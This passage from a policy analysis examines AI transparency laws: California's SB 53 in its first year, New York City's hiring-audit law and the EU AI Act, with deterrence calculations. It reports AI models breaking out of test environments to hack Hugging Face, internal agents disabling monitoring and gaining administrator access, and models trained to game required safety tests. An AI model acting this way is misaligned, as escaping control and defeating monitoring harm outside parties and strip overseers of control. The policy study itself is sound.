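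Employers do have a choice, but they aren't the ones the tool rejects. A diner avoids a dirty restaurant to protect their own health, whereas an employer who switches to a fairer tool mostly protects other people and may have to pay more. Mining companies' investors weren't in danger underground either, but they still reacted, partly because of their values and perhaps partly because violations can lead to fines or closures. Similarly, employers would care more about a figure of 60% if it made them likely to lose a discrimination case. Much of disclosure's effect would then depend on the law.

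The research on conflicts of interest also suggests that if a vendor warns recruiters that its scores are less reliable for people with gaps in employment, recruiters might still rely on the scores too much. The vendor, meanwhile, might feel that it has done its duty and leave the fault in place. It is uncertain whether people react to software as they do to a human adviser, but this would be easy to test.

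### Frontier models

If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, most victims would probably not be customers of the company that trained the model. Customers mainly compare models on price and ability, and get little direct benefit from choosing one that is harder to misuse. Archon Fung made a related point about mortgages in an interview with CommonWealth Beacon, saying that better information for borrowers would have solved part of the problem, but that more traditional regulation was also needed because some of the activity took place far upstream of them.

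Investors could put pressure on AI developers as they did on mining companies. But mining companies get citations often enough for investors to compare their records, and investors know what an inspector means by an imminent danger. AI catastrophes are too rare to compare, so readers of AI disclosures have to rely on safety tests. Two developers can run different tests and both describe their model as low risk. The 2025 transparency index found that developers often give too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests. A developer could also train a model to do well on the tests it has to report without making it safer in other respects, much as factories switched to chemicals they didn't have to report.

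The biggest difference between these cases and AI is timing. A restaurant can get a C for hygiene, lose customers and then clean its kitchen, and the county can accept some food poisoning in the meantime. If a model could contribute to mass deaths, disclosure has to lead to a fix before release. Companies sometimes act early, as the manufacturers did when they promised to cut emissions before the first figures appeared. A frontier developer might fix a dangerous fault to avoid reporting it in its system card, but only if it expects someone to penalize it for the bad result.

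In other ways, disclosure could work better for frontier models than for older products. There are only a few frontier developers, so researchers and journalists can follow each of them closely. Some business customers have the expertise to run their own tests. Carmakers need three or four years to redesign a car that buyers have rejected because of its safety ratings, but an AI developer can sometimes change a model's safeguards in days. Step four is the weakest part of the cycle, because the people with the most to lose have very little influence over the developer.

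### A study that would settle the matter

A government could test whether disclosure changes how employers use hiring tools by running an experiment, as researchers did when they randomly changed the rules for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. It could randomly assign a few thousand employers to four groups. The first would publish nothing, the second would publish its own figures on how men and women fared, and the third would publish figures that an inspector had checked. The fourth would publish checked figures and also have to fix any tool that fell below a set standard.

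Researchers would need data from all four groups, including the employers that published nothing. Given what happened in Los Angeles, they should also measure something other than the published figure. For example, they could send each employer pairs of made-up applications that differed only in the applicant's sex or a gap in employment. If employers that published unchecked figures became as fair as those under inspection, the case for relying on disclosure would be much stronger. If only the last group improved, governments would know they needed the power to order changes.

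There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups like this, but an experiment could compare different risks within each company. An outside organisation could test every major model for 40 kinds of unsafe behaviour, publish the results for 20 chosen at random, and check a year later whether the published half had improved more. It would also have to check whether the unpublished half had got worse, since developers might move staff from those problems to the published ones. The organisation couldn't ethically keep quiet about an urgent danger, so the experiment would work only for less serious faults. Someone would still have to judge whether the result applied to catastrophic ones.

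## Whether a legal duty to disclose closes the gap: California's first year

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law to make frontier developers publish safety documents and follow them. One year is too short to measure its effect on safety. But in 2026 there were a serious incident, two accusations that a company had broken the law, and a lawsuit by the state, which give some evidence of where the law helps and where it doesn't.

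### What the law requires

The act applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

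Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

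The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The act doesn't say what the answers should be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that a company could say it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

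But a large developer must comply with whatever it has published. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model for two weeks before release. Skipping the test would then be illegal for that company, but not for a competitor that never made the commitment.

A company can still change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or the justification. The company also doesn't have to list what it changed, which leaves room for the silent revisions that Zhu found. Under the 30-day rule, a company might weaken a commitment on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March. The act doesn't make clear whether the old version, still the only one public on 10 March, would bind the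 company that day.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer must include a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, and keep the full version for five years.

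Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

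The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. The penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than each of those developers earned on an average day of the previous year.

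*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was stronger before the technology industry lobbied against it. The bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a summary on the California State Senate's website. A company that followed its own framework and still caused a disaster would therefore owe nothing under SB 53, though victims could sue under other laws.

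New York and Illinois modeled their own laws on SB 53. They require companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, which could give officials time to warn other possible victims, but only if the event counts as an incident. ARI noted that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, also required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. A rule like that lets a court decide that a company promised too little, while SB 53 lets it decide only that the company broke its promises or didn't publish what it should have.

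### An incident the law may not have covered

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 names unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control among the dangers it addresses, so one might expect OpenAI to have had a duty to report the break-in. But the act counts only four things as critical safety incidents:

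- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

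The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion. The remaining question is whether the models used deception. They had clearly got past OpenAI's controls, but a model can do that by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone. Lawyers could also disagree about what the test was designed to provoke, and the act doesn't specify when a catastrophic risk has become "materially" higher. The developer has to make these judgements first, because at that point only it has the facts.

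*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. In December, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether companies had to report any of the year's incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan had just introduced a bill (AB 1) to widen the law, so she has a reason to emphasise its flaws. Still, "unclear" seems more accurate than the state's answer, because the rule on deception has no minimum amount of damage, even though the incident was plainly too small to count as catastrophic harm.

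In most cases, the enacted law requires companies to report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or huge losses. The State Senate summary of the bill left out that condition and listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report, so even people who followed the bill might have expected the law to cover this incident.

A later event fits the rule on deception better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company, and the deception showed a materially greater danger, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. The public can't find out whether OpenAI did so, because the reports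 are confidential.

OpenAI announced the July break-in itself, before anyone had established that it had to. This is some evidence that companies disclose incidents voluntarily, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack. By the attorney general's account, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept it secret. Incidents with no outside victim are a better test. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

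### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

This would address a weakness in SB 53, which requires a transparency report when a company releases a model but doesn't count letting someone else evaluate the model as a release. Before release, the public has only the company's general framework, and the state has the confidential summaries of internal risks. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental ones that OpenAI was still testing, so a model can evidently do harm before outsiders have a system card to read.

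Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover an attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data, and it would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems. The attorney general's complaint also describes an attack of this last kind, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems. OpenAI did separately ask for rules on protecting internal systems, but a requirement to have protections doesn't by itself require a developer to tell the state when they fail.

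OpenAI might also benefit commercially from stronger rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), technology executive Darren Kimura observes that large companies may be able to absorb the costs while their competitors can't. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most small firms fall outside SB 53 and would escape those costs, though a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI might not. A commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it may be one of the more reliable sources of industry support for a rule, since a company that has just paid for safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

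### The missing risk tiers

In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A more detailed accusation followed in September, after OpenAI published a new document to meet the law's requirements.

The document, called the Frontier Governance Framework, came out in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, and the tier would determine which safeguards the company applied.

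OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found none of the tiers in the system cards. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that policy, for example, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

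This defence is plausible for cyberattacks. If OpenAI ran demanding tests and published an alarming result, the public lost little by getting it under a different label, and a regulator might reasonably treat the missing tier as a paperwork error. The omission is harder to defend for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so there may be no equivalent result under another name.

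It might also matter whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, but a large developer has to publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control and left this out of the system card, it seems to have broken that duty. If it made no assessment, it seems to have broken its duty to follow the framework. OpenAI could probably avoid both conclusions only by showing that its other tests already did what it had promised in the framework.

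No authority has publicly decided the question. The possible penalty is also uncertain because the act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately, which would make twelve violations.

The decision matters more than the fine because if the state accepts that a company can publish one framework to satisfy the law and make its real decisions under another, other developers could do the same. The duty to comply with a published framework would then protect people much less.

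### The state sues under older laws

In response to the incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to prepare new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that his office also subpoenaed the company.

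On 16 November the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing this investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The other law covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Here Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone who relies on a connected computer at risk, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for its own protection.

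The title page doesn't cite SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. But the older laws offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a capped fine. SB 53 leaves this route open by stating that its duties add to those under existing law.

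OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI takes such behaviour seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. The company has pointed to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. These replies don't directly address the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading.

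Bonta described the suit to supporters in a 22 November newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case had not moved beyond the filing by then, so the suit's claims about what OpenAI knew remain accusations.

The lawsuit also affects how much credit SB 53 deserves. If Bonta can sue over misleading safety assurances under an older law, a company could already get into legal trouble for breaking a published promise, at least when the promise deceived people. SB 53 adds a duty to make safety promises and lets the state penalize a broken one without showing that it misled anybody.

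### SB 53 and the five conditions

SB 53 partly ensures that companies' commitments are specific enough for others to tell when they are broken. The risk tiers are a good example, because anyone can check whether a system card contains them. But the law also gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises four risk ratings for every model can break the law in four ways with each release, while one that promises "appropriate assessments" is much less likely to be prosecuted. The law sets no minimum that would stop the first developer from adopting the second's vague wording.

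The information companies disclose is probably more reliable than before, since a false statement can now bring a fine, but it is far from complete. The incident rules may have missed the year's best-known failure, and any reports OpenAI may have filed are confidential. Companies can also redact their public documents. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith seems fair, because safety testing is uncertain and honest companies will make mistakes. But the state may then have to prove what a company's staff knew, which requires internal records.

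Outsiders can check whether the documents match each other, which is how the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers. But they couldn't tell from the system cards whether OpenAI had done the assessments, or how well. The act doesn't require an outside audit. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand its test results. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident reports and how detailed frameworks should be. ARI expects that, without a requirement for outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

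The attorney general has the power to act, and the lawsuit suggests a motive. The office also needs people who understand the technology, and Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But if the attorney general is busy, short of staff or reluctant, nobody else can enforce the penalties. The Midas Project or a company whose systems an AI had attacked could take an accusation to a journalist, but neither could sue a developer under SB 53 for ignoring its own framework.

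SB 53 is weakest on timing. A company may publish its test results on the day it releases the model, so officials have no guaranteed time to read them first. Incident reports arrive only after the incident. Bonta sued nearly four months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a lawsuit of this kind, but the attack lasted only about two and a half days. The act gives no one the power to suspend a model while the state investigates. The legislature did not mean the act to do everything, and wrote in its opening findings that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

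SB 53 still gave safety commitments a legal force that the voluntary ones lacked. In 2023, a company that broke its commitments to the White House risked only criticism. In 2026, OpenAI published a framework because the law required one, a small non-profit compared it with three releases, and the company had to defend itself against an accusation of breaking the law. If the attorney general agrees, the company faces a penalty. A legally binding commitment is also more useful to employees, who can tell a manager that skipping an assessment would be illegal as well as unwise.

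### What would show that the law works

The Midas Project's accusation is the most immediate test of the law. If the attorney general investigates it and explains the result, companies will learn how literally they must follow their frameworks. Even without a case, OpenAI could start publishing a tier for each of the four risks. That would be modest evidence that the law changes conduct. The evidence would be stronger if a high tier led the company to add a safeguard it would otherwise have left out.

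The state's first annual summary of incidents will also be informative, though it won't name companies. Developers have publicly disclosed dozens of cases in which they lost control of a model, so if the summary covers only one or two incidents, then almost certainly either the definition is too narrow or companies aren't reporting. If it covers many, officials may be learning things that companies wouldn't have told them voluntarily. The number of incidents alone would be a poor measure of safety, because a company that reports 80 one year and 120 the next may have become either more dangerous or better at noticing incidents.

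Researchers could test whether the threat of penalties makes frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues have already graded twelve frameworks from before the law took effect. Applying the same criteria to the versions in force in 2027 would show how many precise promises had become discretionary. Developers that SB 53 doesn't cover would be an imperfect comparison group, since they differ from the covered companies in size and in the risks of their models.

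One of the main arguments for starting with disclosure was that a law like SB 53 would produce the evidence for better laws. California is already considering changes, less than a year after the act took effect, but most of the publicly known evidence behind them came from companies' voluntary announcements and the attorney general's investigation. The act also provides for the state's Department of Technology to review each year, starting by 1 January 2027, which models and developers the law covers. That review doesn't include what counts as a critical safety incident, so legislators will have to fix that definition themselves.

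## Whether detailed rules are obeyed: New York City's hiring-tool law and the EU AI Act

SB 53 makes frontier developers keep promises they write themselves. New York City and the European Union have instead written detailed requirements into law, the city for hiring tools and the EU for much of the AI industry. A company that breaks one of these rules can't defend itself by saying it never promised anything, but it may still expect to go unpunished.

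### What New York City requires

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. It applies to employers who use automated tools to choose among applicants or candidates for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

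The auditor has to work out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The main result is the impact ratio, which JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* defines as follows:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

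In the earlier example of warehouse supervisors, 24% of women and 40% of men got through, so the impact ratio for women was 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal a problem that the separate figures hide. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
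| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

Women get through at 85% of the rate of men (165 of 400 against 290 of 600), and Black applicants get through at 84% of the rate of other applicants (120 of 300 against 335 of 700). Neither figure looks alarming, but Black women get through at only 60% of the rate of white men.

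The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense because a rate based on a handful of people is unreliable, but it means the smallest groups may never find out how the tool treats them.

American employers and regulators often use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking laws against discrimination. The city relied on applicants to avoid employers with bad figures, and on employers to choose fairer tools for fear of losing applicants or being sued.

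### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

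Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything, so they don't conclude that the roughly 95% without a published audit were breaking the law. They call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it.

The difficulty comes mostly from the law's definition of a hiring tool. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and CV 30% each needs an audit. Another employer using the same software may not need one if it gives the score and the interview 35% each and the CV 30%, because the score doesn't outweigh every other factor.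 Applicants can't see these weights, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the law essentially leaves companies to decide whether it covers them.

There are other innocent explanations. An employer might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might email its notice to applicants, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply. But an employer might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and withheld it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

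The audits that employers published probably give too favorable a picture of hiring tools. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

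An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to hide it, because a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case. Employers with good results risk much less by publishing. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools as a whole look better than they are.

The study covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, and it took place only a few months after the law took effect, so the share of employers publishing audits may have changed a lot. The problem with the definition remains, because DLA Piper's summary from January 2026 gives the same three tests.

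### How the city enforced the law

City officials can ask an employer how it uses its software, so they should be able to find out what the students couldn't. But the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, was poorly prepared to do this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. It had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

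In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's hotline pretending to have complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

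The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the way companies posted the results. All 32 companies were known to have published audits, so neither review covered employers that had hidden a bad result or never hired an auditor.

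The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very convincing given how little it had looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on them. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

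Complaints are a particularly bad way to enforce this law. If an employer doesn't give the required notice, applicants don't learn that software assessed them, so they have no reason to complain. Applicants who know enough to complain mostly applied to employers that obeyed at least part of the law.

Enforcement may improve under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the agency will be more aggressive in its enforcement in general, helped by more money and staff. But even with more staff, the agency would have to work out which employers the law covers. The city could make this much easier by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file the declaration would then be a clear violation.

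### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes something like this declaration. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, but exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons. A hiring tool that doesn't appear in the database would therefore look suspicious. But companies don't have to follow most of the rules on high-risk systems yet.

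The Act's transparency duties are about what people can see. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must identify themselves and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes have to label them. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop that must put up a notice because its cameras analyse customers' emotions. This duty doesn't stop the shop from using the cameras.

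The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and run high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A company must manage the system's risks, look for bias and correct it, make the system accurate and robust enough, and keep monitoring it after sale. Before selling the system, the company must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. An employer could comply with New York's law by publishing figures that show a hiring tool is badly biased, whereas a vendor selling that tool in Europe would have to correct the bias.

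Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have a third set of duties. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way. Signing makes it easier for a developer to demonstrate compliance, though it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.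 The code is therefore a guideline backed by law, roughly the arrangement Lundgren had in mind when defending guidelines against Munn.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to give companies more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) produced this timetable:

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | No change |
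| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

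The delay affects the duties most likely to change how a hiring tool works. A vendor can sell a tool in Europe without meeting those duties for 16 months after the original date, although older discrimination and privacy laws still apply.

For some tools the gap could last much longer. The duties don't apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date in December 2027, unless the vendor significantly changes its design. A vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those meant for private employers have no such deadline. This gives vendors a reason to release tools just before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements, even ones that might make the tools fairer.

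The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support this understanding, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office can inspect offices in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the developer offers commitments during an investigation, the office can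 make them binding and fine the developer for breaking them.

The office used its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission didn't reveal who received them.

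In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully" was an exaggeration, because the EU had just postponed the high-risk rules. But by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The publicly known enforcement so far consists of questions and investigations, and it is too early to expect a fine.

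The investigation may reveal a gap like the one in SB 53. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them. If it doesn't, the Commission could have strong powers over a chatbot on sale in Europe but none over a more dangerous model in a laboratory.

The Commission also needs people who can do the work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This might be enough to question a few large developers closely, but Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened confidential channels for complaints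 and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of such incidents sooner.

National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

### When breaking a rule pays

A simple calculation helps to compare these laws. If a company cares only about money, a rule deters it when

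chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Detection here means that the authority finds the violation, proves it and imposes the penalty. The maximum penalties below come from the laws, but the gains, the company's size and the chances of detection are illustrative assumptions.

In New York City, fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continues all year could cost up to $547,500. If an audit costs $20,000 and publishing a bad result would add $100,000 in expected legal costs, skipping both saves $20,000 for an employer with a fair tool and $120,000 for one with an unfair tool.

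If a developer with a turnover of $20 billion gained $50 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early, the penalty under SB 53 would be at most $1 million per violation. Under the EU AI Act, it could reach 3% of turnover, or $600 million.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Assumed gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, fair tool | $547,500 | $20,000 | 4% |
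| New York City, unfair tool | $547,500 | $120,000 | 22% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $50 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $50 million | 8% |

New York's law therefore puts the least pressure on the employers it most needs to reach. The actual chance of detection also seems to have been far below 4%. If the agency examines one in ten employers each year and notices one violation in 17, as it did in its review of the 32 companies, the chance is about 0.6% and the expected penalty is about $3,200. If it examined half the employers and noticed half the violations, the expected penalty would rise to about $137,000, enough to deter both employers without changing the fines.

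An employer's total fine also depends on how the city counts violations. Wright and colleagues think it is unclear whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If each applicant counts as a violation, an employer that fails to notify 5,000 people could owe $2.5 million even at $500 each.

SB 53 has the opposite problem. Even if California caught every violation, the developer in this example would pay $1 million and keep $49 million. To make the breach unprofitable, the state would need to prove more than 50 separate violations or use older laws to recover the profits, as it is trying to do in its case against OpenAI.

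The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter violations, but authorities rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expects a tenth of it, or $60 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 83% to deter it. An order to withdraw the model might be a bigger threat. If the model earns $10 million a day, a 30-day withdrawal would cost the developer $300 million in sales, and customers might not come back.

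The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Companies also worry about their reputation, and many obey laws without working out whether it pays. In Wright and colleagues' study, 18 employers posted audits even though they had very little reason to expect a fine. But the calculation is probably a reasonable guide to the behavior of companies that would rather not comply.

### Paperwork and delay

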